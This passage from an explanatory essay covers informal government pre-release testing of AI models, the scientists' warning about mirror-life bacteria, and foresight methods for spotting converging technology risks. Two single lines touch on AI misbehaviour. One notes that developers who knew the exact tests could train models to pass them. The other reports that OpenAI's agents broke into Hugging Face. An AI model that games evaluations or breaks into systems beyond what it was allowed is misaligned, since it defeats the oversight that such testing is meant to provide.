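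Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concluded that these actions amount to a licensing system. A company that has seen the government take a competitor's products off the market for 19 days is unlikely to treat a request for early access as optional.

The government justifies early access on national security grounds. Officials who test a model before its release can warn the people it might endanger and ask for changes while the developer still controls every copy. Export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries, and an online model can reach users abroad as soon as it goes on sale. A voluntary framework is also quicker to set up than a licensing law, which Congress might take years to pass.

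Critics of the arrangement can accept all of that and still object to how the government uses its power. A licensing law would normally specify which models need approval, who decides, how long they may take and how a company can appeal. Under an informal system, officials could favour one company over another, or hold back a model for reasons unrelated to safety, and outsiders would have trouble finding out. Customers also can't plan for a withdrawal if they don't know what would trigger it.

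In early November the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). There are sound reasons to keep parts of it secret. If developers knew the exact tests, they could train their models to pass them. A list of the abilities that most worry officials could guide an attacker. Companies will also share more if they trust the government not to reveal their plans to competitors.

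Those reasons do not apply to the framework's basic rules. The government could publish the criteria for choosing models, the time limits and the number of releases it has delayed without revealing any test questions. METR was at least able to tell readers which of its conclusions depended on redacted evidence, but the administration has not told the public even that much about its own decisions.

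## Warning about mirror life before anyone can build it

Mirror life does not exist, and most experts think nobody could create it for at least ten years. The bird flu viruses, Google's circuits and Anthropic's unreleased models, by contrast, all existed before people argued about how much to disclose. The biologists who came to fear mirror life had to decide whether to publicise the danger before anyone could create it. A warning might stop laboratories from trying, but it might also interest someone who wanted to do harm.

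### A mirror-image microbe

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Chemists call this property chirality. All known life uses right-handed DNA and builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids. In a mirror organism, all these molecules would be reversed. Existing life could not evolve into a mirror organism, because evolution works in small steps and all the molecules would have to reverse at once.

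Biological molecules work by fitting together, and a reversed molecule often doesn't fit. The enzymes that break down ordinary proteins can't bind to mirror proteins, so these last much longer in the body. Chemists hope to use them in long-acting drugs for diseases such as HIV and Alzheimer's, according to Zimmer (2024) in the *New York Times*.

The same property could make a mirror bacterium dangerous. The immune system might not detect it, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and most antibiotics would probably fail. In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, though they acknowledged that their analysis was uncertain.

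### From an exciting idea to a private warning

In 1992, after chemists had made the first mirror protein, a letter in *Science* pointed out that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life. It urged anyone hoping to make them to consider this first, as Smith (2025) reminded a National Academies workshop in *Opening remarks*. Biologists took little notice, because nobody was close to making a mirror organism.

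In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation. They were enthusiastic about mirror bacteria, and the foundation awarded $4 million that year to a team that wanted to build mirror cells. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who was at the meeting, later said that "there was not an immunologist or an infectious disease person in the room". *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) adds that neither the chemists who made mirror molecules nor the biologists trying to build cells knew how far the other group had got.

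The warning began with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a charitable funder that had studied catastrophic biological risks since about 2016. In 2019 it began funding research on these risks by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT. In February 2022, Esvelt described his fears about mirror life to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, over dinner near Washington, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Neither Relman nor the ecologists and immunologists he consulted could find one.

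By early 2024 a larger group was treating the danger as a hypothesis and trying to disprove it. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, was not worried at first, because the body can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he considered that immune cells must detect an invader before the body makes antibodies, and that they use receptors that are themselves left- or right-handed.

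The group spent the second half of 2024 writing up its findings and briefing the White House, American research funders, the United Nations and the governments of Britain and Singapore. Glass told Ornes that they were "trying to not blindside anybody". One manuscript has "Confidential: Not for Further Circulation" on every page. On 12 December *Science* published the article, signed by 38 scientists from nine countries, and the group released a 299-page technical report.

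A funder that looks for catastrophic risks is more likely than most to find one, so its involvement is a reason for some caution. But several authors had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and scientists rarely look for reasons to abandon their own projects. Their attempt to disprove the danger relied on existing research and expert judgment, because there is no mirror bacterium to test.

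### Why the authors published

The group's main reason for warning publicly was that scientists were already moving towards mirror life with good intentions. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the technical report warned that if nobody raised serious concerns, ordinary research would probably lead to the creation of mirror life. A private warning could have reached the laboratories the group knew about, but not those that took up the idea later. The group also wanted critics to look for mistakes, and invited evidence it had not considered. It is also easier to give up a line of research before companies and careers depend on it.

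Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity expert at King's College London who was not involved, called the decision "a role model of responsible science today", according to Zimmer.

The obvious objection to a public warning is that it also alerts people who would like to have a microbe that might defeat every natural defence. George Church, who co-wrote the warning, said that a "sufficiently mischievous" person could already start from published research. If he is right, keeping quiet would not have removed the technical knowledge, but fewer people would have had a reason to look for it.

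The answers to Shevlane and Dafoe's questions about attackers and defenders mostly favour publishing the warning. The idea of mirror life had been public since 1992, and *Wired* had described its dangers in 2010. The new information was a detailed argument that the harm could be enormous, and nobody yet had the skill to build a mirror bacterium. The people most likely to create one were legitimate scientists, whom a warning could dissuade. Shevlane and Dafoe considered only deliberate misuse, so their framework leaves out this benefit.

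Publication will look riskier as the skills needed to build mirror life spread, because the warning will still be in print. The technical report is also harder to defend than the article, since it discusses how feasible mirror bacteria are as well as how dangerous. Readers needed some of the detail on feasibility to judge how soon to act. The authors could have published a summary and given the rest to vetted readers, but critics would then have had less reason to believe them.

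### What followed

Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, and her colleagues gave up their work on mirror cells. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that scientists elsewhere scaled back or abandoned similar projects. Those who issued the warning believe that nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria, though they could easily miss a secret project.

Several of the authors helped set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which has supported meetings on the risks. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes an American meeting on safety that more than 125 people attended. After these meetings, funders and public bodies began to take positions.

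| Organisation | Position on mirror organisms |
|---|---|
| Alfred P. Sloan Foundation | Will not fund research leading to a mirror microbe |
| Renaissance Philanthropy (November 2025) | Will not fund research towards creating them |
| UK Research and Innovation (October 2025) | Added mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse |
| UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | Recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium |
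| UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board (March 2026) | Warned that the ability to create them is growing |
| US government (July 2026) | Banned federal funding for creating them |

The American ban came 19 months after the article and is part of the wider policy on dangerous pathogen research. It is the strongest measure in the table, but it restricts only federal funding. As of September, no government had passed a law against creating mirror life, according to the *Science* report that 虎嗅网 published in Chinese.

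That is still much earlier than with bird flu, when the government wrote its rules after the viruses existed. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) found the difference reassuring. Both were founding members of the American biosecurity board that later reviewed the bird flu papers.

### Scientists who think a ban is premature

Some biologists doubt that a mirror bacterium would be dangerous. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas said that it would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. He was also unconvinced by a warning made so long before the technology exists. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, a leading maker of mirror molecules, says that mirror organisms are far beyond present science and that a broad moratorium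 on early research would be premature.

*Mirror life at the crossroads* (Fujiwara, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) describes similar doubts at two scientific meetings in Japan. One leading researcher suggested that even 100 years might not be enough to create mirror life. Chikara Furusawa, who studies how microbes evolve, argued that escaped mirror bacteria would be short of food and would adapt slowly because they could not exchange genes with natural microbes. He thought the global threat was relatively low. At one of the meetings, most participants saw nothing wrong with creating mirror cells that were fragile and securely contained.

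Adamala and colleagues had anticipated that proposal, arguing that once somebody had made a fragile version, others could copy the method and leave out the safeguards. Daisuke Kiga, who told the Japanese meeting that fragile mirror cells should be allowed, accepted that someone might "upgrade" them. Furusawa's argument about slow adaptation does not apply to this risk, because it concerns bacteria evolving on their own, not people improving them on purpose. The case for stopping early therefore holds even if the first mirror cell would die as soon as it left the laboratory.

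Imperiale and Casadevall point out that animals can make antibodies to mirror amino acids, which some ordinary bacteria have on their surfaces. But they think other important immune responses to mirror life would probably fail, and would not want to rely on this partial defence.

Scientists can investigate some of these questions without making anything dangerous. The computer simulations in *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* suggest that antibiotics would bind less well to mirror bacteria, which supports one part of the warning. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy organisation, thinks researchers should check the immune system next. His centre has listed experiments that would not bring mirror life any closer.

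Other critics worry more about losing useful chemistry. Adamala and colleagues had recommended no new restrictions on mirror drugs or most other mirror molecules. According to the UK Government's *Mirror life* (2025), an expert meeting chaired by Britain's chief scientific adviser in January 2025 also distinguished mirror components from anything that can reproduce itself. Imperiale and Casadevall asked whether the research meets an important need, whether suitable experts have weighed its risks and benefits, and whether scientists can minimise the dangers. They concluded that most mirror molecules meet these criteria but mirror organisms do not.

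The hardest disagreement is over mirror ribosomes. Ribosomes are the parts of a cell that make proteins, and a mirror version might produce mirror drugs more efficiently than chemists can now. It would also remove a major obstacle to mirror life. Adamala would stop before building one, while Zhu thinks the medical benefits justify the work. At the Japanese meeting, most researchers resisted any "red line" that might prohibit their own research.

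A ban on mirror organisms would sacrifice few benefits, because chemists can make the useful molecules in other ways. A ban on mirror ribosomes could prevent medicines from being developed, so it needs stronger evidence. Managed access is a possible compromise. The chief scientist of one biotechnology company told the Japanese meeting that a firm with a mirror protein-making system would probably sell it only to authorised customers.

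Esvelt wants to pause the work, perhaps indefinitely, arguing that no economic gain is worth risking humanity's future. Taken alone, that argument would justify stopping any research that someone could imagine causing a big enough disaster. Participants in Japan made a similar point with the joke about "dihydrogen monoxide", in which a list of true hazards makes water sound like a poison. The argument is more convincing for mirror organisms because specialists tried and failed to refute the danger, and because the benefits of creating them are small.

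### A proposed observatory at the United Nations

The mirror life warning depended on one funder's interests and a few persistent scientists. Foresight, the organised study of possible future developments, is meant to make such warnings depend less on luck.

In January 2019, a month before the Virginia meeting, the United Nations University published a proposal for doing this internationally. Eleonore Pauwels's *The New Geopolitics of Converging Risks* examined how AI was combining with biotechnology, cyber technology, robotics and other dual-use fields. It argued that the UN had few tools for anticipating the results, and used scenarios to explore opportunities and risks.

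Pauwels recommended a Global Foresight Observatory for AI Convergence, in which a small foresight team inside the UN would bring together governments, companies and other groups and teach them a shared method. They would write scenarios for particular problems, work out who needed to be involved as technologies combined, and agree on ways to use technology responsibly to prevent harm.

There is no public sign that the UN built the observatory. Years later, a UN funding document published by UNDP, the UN's development agency, still called the organisation's use of science "fragmented, siloed, and reactive". The Secretary-General had set up a Scientific Advisory Board to help fix this, and the university centre where Pauwels worked helps prepare the board's briefings. The board's *Horizon Scanning 2026* (2026) drew on 192 scientists and technologists from many regions and disciplines.

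The board does part of what Pauwels wanted, but its record on mirror life is modest. Its briefing appeared 15 months after the *Science* article and was useful for governments that had missed the original warning, but the board had not discovered the danger. An observatory would have done better only if it had given people from separate fields time to test a vague worry together, as Relman's group did.

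### How scanning and scenarios work

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of change. The results feed into foresight, in which people decide what the signs mean and what to do about them. Joinson, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Trends and Horizon-Scanning Report 1*, describe an exercise for British cyber security researchers that ran from September 2025 to May 2026:

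1. Two researchers searched business forecasts, government documents and research programmes, and listed more than 80 technologies.
2. The team merged or dropped some, put those that seemed too distant on a "watch list", and kept 63.
3. Experts, mostly from universities and the public sector, rated the 63 for their likely effect on cyber security. Some then examined the highest-rated ones in more detail. This is a Delphi study, a way of finding out where experts agree through repeated rounds of questions.
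4. Workshops explored how the technologies might interact with politics, regulation and human behaviour.
5. The team combined the results into seven themes and five gaps in research, which will guide future funding.

Only 44 people completed the first round of the Delphi study. A list compiled from existing forecasts also tends to repeat what forecasters already believe. The team dropped phage therapy, which uses viruses to treat bacterial infections, because it had no obvious connection with cyber security. That was reasonable for this exercise, but if researchers in every field drop the items that belong to neighbouring fields, nobody may examine a danger that lies between them.

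The team's forecast dates are another weak point. The team expected AI agents that set their own goals to reach mainstream use between 2030 and 2035. In July 2026, a month after the report came out, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That forecast may still prove right, but a technology can cause serious trouble long before most people adopt it.

Experts also find it hard to think of combinations of technologies. Participants in the British study by Dwyer and Brough named nine pairs, such as quantum technology with facial recognition, but no group of three. Mirror life is the kind of combination they missed, since recognizing its danger took knowledge of chemistry, synthetic biology and immunology. The study's advice to concentrate on technologies close to deployment may suit cyber security, where engineers can often patch a product after release, but it would be too late to start at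 that stage with an organism that nobody could recall.

Dwyer and Brough found that experts struggled to discuss convergence in the abstract and needed a more structured method. Scenarios can provide one. Ireland reports that the research organisation RAND has written several about mirror life. In some, the tools of synthetic biology spread widely through society, and in others, political tension leads a state to seek a new biological weapon. RAND uses the scenarios to test whether existing oversight would cope.

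For example, suppose a private laboratory in a country without relevant laws announces that it will make a mirror cell within two years. Participants ask who would find out first, whether any funder or regulator could stop the work, and which suppliers could refuse to help. If they can suggest only a letter of protest, they have found a gap in the rules without having to predict that such a laboratory will exist.

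Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe said that many scientists and officials at first thought self-regulation might be enough. After hearing the scenarios, many of the experts decided that current controls were inadequate. Scenarios can therefore change minds, but the new opinions may not be more accurate, because a vivid story can make an unlikely event seem probable. Scenarios are safer to use for finding missing safeguards than for estimating how likely a disaster is.

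### Sharing worries without guiding attackers

To foresee threats, people in many fields have to share their worries, because each may know only part of the problem. But a public list of those worries could show an attacker where to look. The British cyber security list is probably harmless, since entries such as "6G" and "delivery drones" are very broad. A more useful list would name particular combinations and the obstacles that still prevent harm, but those details would also help attackers more.

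The mirror life group started in private and published later. Its confidential stage included chemists, immunologists, ecologists and plant scientists. Nobody has publicly linked any attempt at misuse to the eventual article, but that is weak evidence of safety because the technology does not exist yet. A drawback of the private stage was that some participants in the Japanese meeting felt regulation was about to arrive without enough discussion. Koichi Mikami, a social scientist, told them that researchers should not settle the matter among themselves, because the public has a stake in it.

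Another approach is to publish the limits on research but not the reasoning behind every detail. NTI's *Risky Business* proposes that international experts identify the advances that mirror life would require and set boundaries around the riskiest work. A complete list of those advances would also give milestones to anyone trying to build mirror life. Officials could publish broad categories and give the details in confidence to funders, laboratories and suppliers. Scientists whose work fell near a boundary would need a way to ask about it and to appeal.

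A warning is also easier to justify if defenders can use it. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* proposes a way to detect mirror organisms, and the antibiotic simulations tested part of the original warning. Such work would have been much harder to attract if the problem had been kept secret. Adamala and colleagues want any research on countermeasures to be open and international, because other governments might mistake a secret defensive programme for a weapons project.

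The standing task force that Dwyer and Brough's experts wanted could keep the sensitive details and bring in new specialists as concerns changed. Nobody has tested whether such a group would find dangers earlier than existing committees do. It would at least need members from fields that seem irrelevant, as immunology did in Virginia in 2019.

RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published in November 2026, still puts the possible arrival of mirror life ten to 30 years away. Zakaria says many people involved think it is too early to act, and she asks them what signs show this. She wants them to agree in advance which developments would call for intervention and who is responsible for watching for them.
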